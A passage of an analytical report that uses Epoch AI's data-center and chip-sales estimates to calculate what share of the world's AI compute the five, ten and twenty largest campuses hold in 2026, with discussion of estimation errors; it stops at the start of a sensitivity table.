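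The peak PUE of 1.4 is less certain. Crusoe says it designs its data centers for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, and the peak should be somewhat higher. If the peak PUE were 1.3, the same 147 MW would provide 113 MW of IT power per building, 8 percent more than at 1.4. This uncertainty no longer affects Abilene's IT estimate, which now matches the companies' own figures, but it would matter at a site where only the facility power is known.

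Nvidia rates a cabinet of 72 GB200 chips at 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip. The dense rate is half that, so each chip counts as 2.53 H100e. The newer GB300 cabinet has the same 8-bit rating, so each of its chips also counts as 2.53 H100e.

The figure of 2,090 watts per chip is doubtful for Abilene, because the change log implies that six of its eight buildings have the newer B300 chips, which go into GB300 servers and use more power. If each B300 needs 2,216 watts and each of the other chips 2,090, all 403,200 chips would need about 880 MW, 7 percent more than the listed 824 MW. Either Epoch's IT overhead of 1.14 is a little too high for Abilene, or the newer buildings have fewer chips than Epoch assumes. An overhead low enough to close the gap would be well within the range of 1.00 to 1.35 that Epoch allows elsewhere.

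Oracle's reports of its deliveries are the best check on the number of chips. Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* reported in late 2025 that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200 chips. Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered another 131,000 there between June and August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 in that earlier quarter. The total is about 296,000, excluding one winter quarter. By Epoch's count, the six buildings delivered by September would hold 302,400 chips.

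The same deliveries suggest that Epoch's date for Building 4 was still slightly too early. By the end of May, Oracle had delivered about 165,000 chips, plus any from the missing quarter. That is enough for a little over three buildings, but Epoch counts four from 23 May.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model predicted it almost exactly in both. For other sites it compared the model's predictions with reference values, such as an IT power figure calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of those values.

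This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. Some of the reference values are estimates. Epoch also adjusted the model using the same reference data after initially finding larger errors, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would do on a new site. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

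A further, more cautious analysis that Epoch mentions in a note suggests that 80 percent of IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 800 MW, that means a range of about 570 to 1,120 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside it. The estimate for Abilene should be much more certain, because its builder and the owner of its chips have both published figures. Many sites have no such disclosures, and for them the error is large enough to change the ranking of campuses.

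Errors partly cancel when several sites are added together. If the errors were independent and followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for percentage errors), the estimated total IT power of the five largest campuses would have an 80 percent chance of being within about 17 percent of the truth. But some errors are shared across sites. Epoch uses the same IT overhead, 1.14, for every chip, so if that figure is too low, Epoch will overestimate the number of chips at every site where it calculates the number from power. The factor of 1.4 also covers only power, and any mistake about the type of chip adds to the error in compute.

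### Fairwater Wisconsin

The cooling model can produce a badly wrong estimate if researchers misidentify the equipment. When Epoch first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated the power at 1.5 GW, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water.

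The mistake is understandable because Microsoft's fans are slightly larger than those on Google's towers in Omaha. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 of them, each 20 feet across. But the Omaha towers use evaporation, which lets each fan remove far more heat, and they have about 15 MW of cooling capacity per fan. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW, or about 2 MW per fan if all 172 serve that building.

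The original 1.5 GW was therefore three to four times the current estimate, depending on whether it referred to facility or IT power. Epoch AI's later *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) expected each building to use around a gigawatt, about double the current estimate once cooling is included, but warned that the Fairwater figures were more speculative than those for other sites.

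Epoch bases its current estimate on company disclosures, regulatory filings, and the availability and efficiency of chips, and doesn't list the cooling model among its evidence. Planning by MISO, the regional grid operator, suggests a higher figure. MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft in Mount Pleasant in 2026, while Epoch expects the first two buildings to have 737 MW of IT power only in February 2027. Epoch acknowledges that the two don't fully agree.

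Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which covers a sister site near Atlanta, does list the cooling model. It also includes drone images, which can show exactly what type of cooling a building has.

### Amazon's standard buildings

Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside because it cools its servers directly with air. According to Epoch, a data center of this design can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but New Carlisle currently uses it, although Epoch lists the type of cooling there as unknown.

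Epoch AI bases its estimates for New Carlisle on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports. Its figures work out to about 57 MW for each of the first 16 buildings. Epoch's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* gives 284 MW for five buildings in Mississippi, also about 57 MW each. Epoch seems to use one figure for the standard building, so if that figure is wrong, its estimates for both campuses will be wrong in the same direction.

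Amazon's own chip count gives some support to these outside estimates. In October 2025, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch estimated that seven buildings were operating there at the time, with computing power equivalent to 300,000 H100 chips. At 0.66 H100 equivalents per Trainium2 chip, that is about 457,000 chips, 9 percent fewer than he said.

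Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-center projects, provides another check. In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, it concluded from its own analysis of satellite images that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch estimated 910 MW of IT power for that month, or about 1,090 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The estimates agree if Cleanview meant facility power.

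The chips in the newest buildings are less clear. According to Epoch's summary, New Carlisle uses Trainium2, and the first 16 buildings have the 754 H100e per megawatt expected for that chip. But buildings 17 and 18 have about 1,040, the same as the future buildings for which Epoch assumes Trainium3, so Epoch has apparently assumed Trainium3 there too. If those two buildings actually contain Trainium2, New Carlisle has about 780,000 H100e instead of 818,000.

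## How is the world total estimated?

Nobody can count all the AI chips installed worldwide, so the denominator of a top-k share is estimated from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips of each type the main designers sold each quarter, converts them to H100e and adds them up. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, soon after for Google and in 2024 for the other designers. The total includes delivered chips that aren't running, so a second step estimates how many are. That step can change a top-k share more than most errors in the sales figures.

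### From Nvidia's revenue to chips

Nvidia sells roughly two-thirds of new AI compute. It reports how much money it makes from AI hardware, but not how many chips it ships. Epoch AI starts with the quarterly revenue that Nvidia labels "compute", which leaves out most networking equipment. It splits that revenue among chip types using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the quarter that ended in April 2025, for example, they said that the new Blackwell generation (the B200 and later the B300) made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue. Then Epoch divides by price:

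Chips sold = compute revenue × that chip's share of revenue ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia doesn't publish prices either, so Epoch estimates them from news reports and analysts. The best evidence is for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had made $100 billion from 4 million of these chips outside China, an average of $25,000 each. Blackwell prices are less certain. Epoch uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and derives a range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300.

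Simplified figures for July to September 2025 show how the calculation works. Nvidia's compute revenue averaged $37 billion a quarter from February to October 2025 ($111 billion in total), so $40 billion is a reasonable round figure for this quarter. The revenue split below is rounded from Epoch AI's estimates for the quarter and leaves out the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that brought in less than 1 percent of revenue.

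| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 128,000 | 1 | 128,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,000 | 357,000 | 2.53 | 903,000 |
| B300 | $23.6 billion | $43,000 | 549,000 | 2.53 | 1,389,000 |
| **Total** | **$40 billion** | | **1,034,000** | | **2,420,000** |

Epoch's full model gives 1.03 million chips and 2.37 million H100 equivalents. The simplified estimate matches these figures, but it uses a split taken from the same model, so the match shows only that the simplification doesn't distort the result.

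The table is more useful for seeing which errors matter. If the B300 cost $38,000, the quarter's total would be 2.60 million H100e, and at $49,000 it would be 2.25 million, a change of 7 or 8 percent either way. Assigning revenue to the wrong chip has less effect. Moving $4 billion from the B300 to the H100 would lower the total by only 3 percent, because the two chips provide fairly similar amounts of compute per dollar.

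A smaller complication is that compute revenue includes some software and cloud rental, which Epoch AI puts at 1 to 4 percent. It also includes some complete servers, whose prices cover more than the AI chips. Epoch widens its price ranges to allow for this.

Huang's disclosures also help check the number of chips. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell, Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and Epoch's to 10.7 million, about 7 percent less. That is close for a model built from revenue and secondhand prices. But if Huang's round numbers are right, the world total is a few percent too low and every campus's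 share is slightly too high.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google doesn't sell its TPUs the way Nvidia sells its chips, but it buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges manufacturing. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2025 financial year. Epoch AI estimates that about 65 percent of this, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, including around $12 billion from Google.

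The price has to be estimated from the cost of making the chip, so Epoch adds up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, and at a gross margin of about 60 percent Google would pay around $12,000. The Information reported the same price, but one research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same money. Such disagreements matter more as shipments grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs with about 2 million H100e of compute in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

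Epoch AI's clearest known error was its estimate of Amazon's Trainium chips. In early January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, partly by scaling up from the two large campuses Amazon runs for Anthropic. A month later, Amazon said that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI had overestimated by a factor of 1.8, and it now uses Amazon's figure. The error amounted to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4 percent of the world total.

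The estimate missed because Epoch had assumed that New Carlisle and the Mississippi site held a smaller share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch thinks the two sites had about 1.03 million between them at the end of 2025, or 74 percent of Amazon's disclosed total. Estimating the world total from the biggest sites would risk the same mistake on a larger scale, so it helps that most of the total used to calculate campus shares is estimated from revenue.

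The estimate for AMD relies mainly on the company's statement that its Instinct AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. AMD doesn't regularly report Instinct revenue separately from that of its ordinary server processors, so for 2025 Epoch had to guess Instinct's share of data-center revenue, with ranges as wide as 25 to 40 percent in one quarter.

Figures for Huawei come from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, Epoch follows the research firm SemiAnalysis in assuming about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip. Bloomberg reported about 300,000, and the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 Ascend chips of all types, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch also covers Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose annual report implies sales of about 110,000 AI chips in 2025. At 0.26 H100e each, these add only about 29,000 H100e.

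Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which apparently uses Epoch's data, gives chip shipments for the last quarter of 2025. These figures show how much each estimate contributes to the total.

| Designer | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 | Share | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% | Reported revenue, Huang's chip counts | Blackwell prices |
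| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Broadcom's revenue | Price, mix of TPU versions |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Partly disclosed revenue | Split between AI chips and other processors |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | Amazon's count of Trainium2 | Older and newer Trainium chips |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Outside analysts | Analysts differ by a factor of two or more |

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Trainium estimates. Amazon's disclosure has made the Trainium2 count much firmer, so the Huawei estimate now looks like the weakest of the five. But even doubling Huawei's shipments would have raised the quarter's total by only 3 percent, while a 10 percent error in the Nvidia estimate would have changed it by more than 6 percent.

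### Sold or running?

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes may be a company that assembles servers. The chips must then be built into servers, shipped to a data center and installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and as "within weeks" later that year. It counts from when the hardware arrives, so these figures exclude any time at the assembler.

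Nobody knows the industry's average deployment lag, so Epoch AI works with two cases. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to enter service, about 16 million H100e were operational on that date, the amount sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were.

This choice alone has a large effect on a campus group's share of world compute. A group with 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have had 6 percent of the compute sold, 7.5 percent of the compute in operation with a one-quarter lag, and 10 percent with a two-quarter lag. Lengthening the lag from one quarter to two raises every group's share by a third. It also raises Epoch's estimate of how much of the world's compute its site list covers.

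The world total should include only running chips, not all chips sold, because Epoch's campus figures include only buildings it thinks are operating. One quarter seems the better central assumption for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, given CoreWeave's experience. A longer average delay is plausible, because a chip can't enter service until its building has power and cooling.

The lag between selling chips and running them matters this much only because sales are growing so fast. If the stock of compute grows 2.6 times a year, the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of all compute ever sold. If sales were steady, that fraction would be much smaller, and counting chips sold instead of chips running would hardly change a campus's share of the world total.

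### Growth and the latest total

The most quoted growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted this trend to the compute sold each quarter, although its headline refers to total capacity. The two grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for a while, which it hasn't been.

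Quarterly sales rose roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that sales had grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July. The rate since 2024 is a better guide than the 2023 rate for estimating the total in late 2026.

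Older totals can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and people may still quote that as the world total. Epoch's Nvidia data at the time ended in October 2025, while the later figure of 20 million runs to the end of December.

The table gives operational compute on four dates, in millions of H100e.

| Date | One-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag | Basis |
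|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 9.3 | 6.7 | Added up from quarterly sales, partly interpolated |
| 31 December 2025 | 16 | 12 | Epoch's estimates |
| 31 March 2026 | 20 | 16 | Epoch's sales totals, moved forward by the lag |
| 3 December 2026 | about 39 | about 31 | Extrapolated |

The June 2025 figures come from Epoch's January table of sales by chip and quarter, which adds up to 9.6 million H100e through March 2025. Replacing the table's old Trainium2 numbers with Epoch's corrected numbers, spread evenly within each half-year, lowers that total by about 0.3 million. The same procedure gives 12.2 million H100e through June 2025 and 16.0 million through September, in line with Epoch's totals for the end of the year.

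The December 2026 figures start from the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and the 4.5 million shipped in that year's last quarter. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5 times a year, or about 26 percent a quarter, cumulative sales would have reached about 39 million by early September 2026. With a one-quarter lag between sale and operation, those chips would be running by early December. The result is almost the same if the operational stock grows 2.6 times a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November for compute capacity. The older rate of 3.3 would give 42 million. The growth rate therefore adds some uncertainty, but less than the choice between a one-quarter and a two-quarter lag.

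### What the total leaves out

A top-k share will look too large if the world total leaves out some compute, and too small if the total still includes chips that should no longer be counted.

The main omission from the total is hardware from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track. These include Intel, the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, and Meta and Microsoft, which design chips for their own use. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch believes that untracked designers account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. If they accounted for the full 10 percent and none of their chips were at the largest campuses, a calculated share of 10 percent would really be 9 percent. Epoch was also still leaving out Amazon's Trainium3 in February 2026,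 which likewise makes a calculated share too high.

Retired chips have the opposite effect, because Epoch AI never subtracts them. The bias can't be very large. In Epoch AI's data, chips sold before 2024 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8 percent of what had been sold by the end of 2025, and many are probably still in use. By late 2026 they were closer to 4 percent of the total sold.

The world total already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to their first buyer, but they are listed under another owner. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate of China's compute, so that estimate is too low. Smuggling doesn't bias the denominator of a top-k share, and it could affect the share only if enough smuggled chips ended up together at a campus that nobody has found.

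### Five owners, many sites

The same sales data also yield a much higher concentration figure. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This measures who owns the chips, not where they are or which frontier developers use them.

To estimate ownership, Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that among the companies. It attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 percent to Oracle.

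Epoch then compares these shares with each company's capital spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. If it had stayed there, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch thought that unlikely and raised Meta's share.

None of this shows how many chips are at any one site. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that it had around 4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag. Google's Omaha campus is large, at about 140,000 H100e, but it would take nearly 30 campuses of that size to hold all of Google's chips. Amazon has concentrated its Trainium2 chips far more, with about three-quarters of them at two campuses, but it also owns many Nvidia chips elsewhere.

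The hyperscalers' rising share of ownership is therefore not evidence that the largest campuses hold a growing share of compute. The same five companies could own more of the world's chips while spreading them over more sites. Ownership can also change without affecting where chips are installed. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. If Anthropic buys chips that Google would otherwise have bought and rented to it, Google's share of ownership will be lower, even if the chips go into the same building.

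## What share of the world's AI compute do the largest campuses hold?

In early December 2026, the five largest campuses held about 12 or 13 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 8 to 22 percent. On 31 March 2026, the ten largest held about 16 percent and the twenty largest about 22 percent. These shares are this report's own calculations from data published by Epoch AI, which does not publish the shares itself.

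### The largest campuses in November 2026

The first five rows follow Epoch's ranking by compute in late November. The other four are the next-largest sites with fairly recent estimates, most from July to September.

| Campus | Chip owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
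| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Google Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 368 | 637,000 | 1,730 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | 473 | about 490,000 (June projection) | 1,040 |
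| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 369 | 446,000 | 1,210 |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 333 | 324,000 | 970 |

The five largest campuses hold about an eighth of the world's AI compute, with a combined 4.85 million H100e and 4.42 GW of IT power. Each belongs to a different company, and none belongs to Google, the largest owner of AI compute. The five largest owners had a much larger share, 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

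Who uses the campuses is less certain than who owns them. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft names OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products as users of the Fairwater network, but does not say how much of it each uses. Epoch AI lists DeepMind only as a possible user of Pryor and, in *Google New Albany* (2026), of New Albany.

The evidence for most of Colossus 2's compute is unusually good. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses chip counts from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. That makes 440,000 chips, or 1,112,000 H100e at 2.53 each. The filing also gives about 830 MW of "compute power" for the three together. Epoch takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone and multiplies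 it by its usual 1.14 to include other IT equipment, which gives 946 MW.

Epoch AI also estimated that the cooling equipment visible in June would support about 850 MW of IT power, and the on-site generation about 900 MW. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1,300 MW of generating capacity at Colossus 2. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 946 MW of IT power would need 1,324 MW, so Cleanview's figure fits well too.

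The last 363,000 H100e are harder to check. In August Epoch expected Colossus 2 to grow from 1,112,000 to 1,824,000 H100e when a third building opened in February 2027. By late November it listed 1,475,000, about half of the expected increase. Either part of the expansion opened early, or Epoch now thinks the existing buildings hold more chips. At the same peak PUE, the new IT figure of 1,246 MW implies over 1,700 MW for the whole facility, so either the site has added a good deal of power since Cleanview's count or it can't run everything at full load.

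Prometheus reached fourth place through capacity that was scheduled to open. Meta houses many of the campus's chips in weatherproof tents, which are quicker to put up than ordinary buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) reports that infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents in one group, and that the campus then had 536,000 H100e. The increase to 770,000 depends on two gas power plants being fully operational, which Epoch dated to 30 November using documents with phrases such as "late 2026". In early September, one of the plants had all its turbines installed, but none were running.

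Pryor's figure is the oddest in the table. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) lists two older Google chips there, the TPU v5p and v5e, yet its estimates work out to 1,730 H100e per megawatt, while even the much newer TPUv7 provides only about 1,400. In the July version of the page, the first building had just 26,000 H100e on 53 MW. The second must therefore have about 1,940 H100e per megawatt, so Epoch has assumed a chip more efficient than the TPUv7 without listing it. At the TPUv7's rate, the campus would have about 470,000 H100e.

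The second building is almost certainly running, which Epoch AI confirmed from drone images of spinning cooling fans on 8 September. Its computing capacity is less certain. In July the researchers expected 763,000 H100e from the same 368 MW, and they have since cut that estimate by a sixth.

### The top five's share

One way to calculate the share is to start from Epoch's list of sites. Let C₅ be the compute of the top five, T the compute of all listed sites, and W the world total. Then:

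C₅ ÷ W = (C₅ ÷ T) × (T ÷ W)

The last term is coverage, which Epoch AI put at 46 percent on 3 December. For the other term, power can stand in for compute. Epoch AI gives 15.7 GW as the combined IT power of the 99 listed sites, and the top five have 4.42 GW of it:

4.42 ÷ 15.7 = 28.1%

28.1% × 46% = 12.9%

Using the ends of the 90 percent interval for coverage, 30 and 79 percent, gives a share of 8 or 22 percent.

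The other way is to divide the top five's compute directly by a world total extrapolated from chip sales, which comes to about 39 million H100e if chips take one quarter to enter service:

4.85 million ÷ 39 million = 12.4%

By this method, Colossus 2 has 3.8 percent of the world's AI compute, and Abilene has 2.6 percent. The other three have about 2 percent each.

The two answers differ by only half a percentage point. One possible reason is that the power-based method assumes the top five sites get as much compute from each megawatt as the other listed sites do. The top five may get slightly less, because New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips lower their average to about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, from about 1,190 without that site. If 46 percent of 39 million H100e is at listed sites, the whole list averages about 1,140 per megawatt, which would explain the gap.

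Alternatively, the world total behind Epoch's coverage figure may be a little lower than 39 million. If the top five have average efficiency, 12.9 percent implies a total of about 37.5 million. The difference is well within the error of any extrapolation over most of a year.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both answers depend on Epoch's chip sales data. If those data were 20 percent too low, both answers would be too high. The comparison does test the extrapolation to December and the use of power in place of compute, and neither seems to distort the result much.

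### A rough top ten for November

Pryor ranks sixth. Epoch AI's slightly earlier November ranking placed it fifth, ahead of Prometheus, so no other site outside today's top five was larger at that time. Between the two rankings, the list grew from 96 to 99 sites and from 15.1 to 15.7 GW. Colossus 2 and Prometheus account for about 0.5 GW of that increase, and the remainder is too small for another very large campus.

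This is enough to put limits on the top ten's total. The campuses in seventh to tenth place can have at most 637,000 H100e each, or 2.55 million together. A low estimate for those four places is about 1.54 million, the combined total of DayOne Nusajaya, Fairwater Wisconsin, Google New Albany and the older Colossus 1, which had 280,000 H100e in Epoch AI's June data.

The ten largest campuses therefore had roughly 7.0 to 8.0 million H100e in late November, or 18 to 21 percent of the world total of 39 million. The range reflects only uncertainty about which sites rank seventh to tenth, not possible errors in the site estimates or the world total.

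### The top ten and twenty in March 2026

A fuller calculation is possible for 31 March 2026 because Epoch AI's June analysis of record-holding sites includes dated estimates for each campus and a world total of 20.2 million H100e for that day.

For each campus, the calculation uses the last estimate dated on or before 31 March. Epoch keeps estimates that set a new world record in a separate series, which is easy to miss. For New Carlisle, the last estimate in the main series before the cutoff is 470,000 H100e, from February, but the record series has 690,000 on 23 March.

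| Rank | Campus | H100e | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 690,000 | 3.4% |
| 2 | Prometheus | 490,000 | 1,180,000 | 5.8% |
| 3 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1,550,000 | 7.7% |
| 4= | Colossus 1 | 280,000 | 1,830,000 | 9.1% |
| 4= | Colossus 2 | 280,000 | 2,110,000 | 10.4% |
| 4= | DayOne Nusajaya | 280,000 | 2,390,000 | 11.8% |
| 7 | Stargate Abilene | 250,000 | 2,640,000 | 13.1% |
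| 8= | Amazon Madison, Mississippi | 210,000 | 2,850,000 | 14.1% |
| 8= | Google New Albany | 210,000 | 3,060,000 | 15.1% |
| 8= | Microsoft Goodyear | 210,000 | 3,270,000 | **16.2%** |
| 11 | Meta Temple | 170,000 | 3,440,000 | 17.0% |
| 12 | Microsoft Project Osmium | 150,000 | 3,590,000 | 17.8% |
| 13 | Google Columbus | 140,000 | 3,730,000 | 18.5% |
| 14= | Alibaba Zhangbei | 130,000 | 3,860,000 | 19.1% |
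| 14= | CoreWeave Denton | 130,000 | 3,990,000 | 19.8% |
| 16 | Google Council Bluffs (East) | 92,000 | 4,082,000 | 20.2% |
| 17 | Google Storey County | 89,000 | 4,171,000 | 20.6% |
| 18 | Google Lancaster | 87,000 | 4,258,000 | 21.1% |
| 19 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 4,338,000 | 21.5% |
| 20 | Fluidstack Lake Mariner | 72,000 | 4,410,000 | **21.8%** |

The combined share rises quickly at first and then flattens out as more campuses are counted. The ten largest campuses had nearly three times as much compute as the next ten, and the remaining eleven operating sites in the data had only about 530,000 H100e between them.

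The calculation excludes the leftover test entry. At 65,000 H100e in March, the entry was too small for the top twenty, so excluding it changes only the whole list's total.

That sum comes to 4.94 million H100e, about 5 percent less than the 5.2 million Epoch AI gives for the same day. Colossus 2 could account for the difference. Epoch dates its doubling to 6 April, and counting the added 280,000 H100e six days early would bring the sum to 5.22 million. Most of the figures are also rounded to two digits, which could shift the top-ten total by up to 50,000.

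Epoch AI has revised some of these numbers since June. The largest change with a published figure is at Prometheus, where Epoch lowered its estimate for March from 490,000 to 419,000 H100e. Using the newer estimates for Prometheus, New Carlisle, Abilene and Colossus 2 lowers the top-ten share from 16.2 to 15.8 percent.

The choice of date affects the share more than these revisions do. Colossus 2 reached 560,000 H100e on 6 April, and Fairwater Wisconsin opened with 450,000 on 16 April. By then the ten largest campuses had 3.79 million H100e, 16 percent more than at the end of March, while the world total had probably grown by about 4 percent. Their share therefore rose from 16 to about 18 percent in just over two weeks.

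The top 13 campuses in the table had 3.73 million H100e in March 2026. That is 14 percent of the roughly 26 million that chipmakers had delivered by then, assuming first-quarter sales grew at the recent rate. The only comparable published share is from Epoch AI, which estimated that 13 American sites held 15 percent of delivered compute in November 2025. The two shares are similar, though the dates and some of the sites differ.

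### Errors at individual sites mostly cancel

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value for record-holding sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. These errors are large for a single campus but partly cancel in a total. If n campuses are the same size and their errors are independent, the percentage error is smaller for the total than for a single campus by a factor of √n, or about 3.2 for ten campuses.

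Real campuses differ in size, so their errors cancel less well. Applying the factor of 1.3 to the three March campuses that had set records that year or the previous autumn (New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta), and 1.5 to the other seven, gives an 80 percent range of about ±11 percent for the top-ten total, which would put the share between 14.4 and 18.0 percent. The range is about ±9 percent for the top twenty and ±12 percent for the top five in November, using 1.3 for all five.

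If all ten errors in March went the same way, the share could be anywhere from 12 to 23 percent. The truth lies somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence, since Epoch uses some of the same assumptions at many sites:

- If the right IT overhead were 1.35 instead of 1.14, Epoch would be overestimating the number of chips by 18 percent wherever it works from power.
- A mistake about which chips Google was buying could affect all six Google campuses in the March top twenty, which have 16 percent of the group's compute.
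- If fitting out a building takes longer than Epoch's rules of thumb allow, many sites will have opening dates that are too early.

These errors affect the largest campuses less because companies have disclosed more about them. The chip counts for Abilene and most of Colossus 2 come from the companies involved, so the 1.14 doesn't affect them. Among November's top five, the 1.14 matters most at Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, which have about a third of the group's compute. Changing it to 1.35 at those two would lower the top-five share from 12.4 to 11.8 percent.

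### Why the largest estimates tend to be too high

The estimated total for the five largest campuses will also tend to be a little too high, because a site that Epoch has overestimated is more likely to make the top five than one it has underestimated. This is true even if the errors across the whole list average out to zero.

Prometheus topped Epoch AI's June ranking with 760,000 H100e from 28 May. Epoch AI now thinks it had only 419,000 then, and dates 770,000 to 30 November. The estimate of its eventual size has barely changed, but the June date was about six months too early. The June data also dated Pryor's capacity too early, giving it 310,000 H100e from 17 May, while Epoch AI's page of late July gave it 26,000.

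Epoch's errors don't always go in this direction, as Colossus 2's growth in November may show. Still, three of the current top five include buildings whose opening nobody seems to have confirmed: the last two at Abilene, the last two at New Carlisle, and the newest tents at Prometheus. If none of them were open yet, Abilene would have 764,000 H100e, New Carlisle 686,000 and Prometheus 536,000. Pryor would replace Prometheus in fifth place, and the top five's total would fall to 4.33 million H100e, or 11.1 percent of the world's AI compute.

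### The world total matters most

The table starts from the sales-based estimate for November and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Top-five share |
|---|---|
| None (4.85 million ÷ 39 million) | 12.4% |
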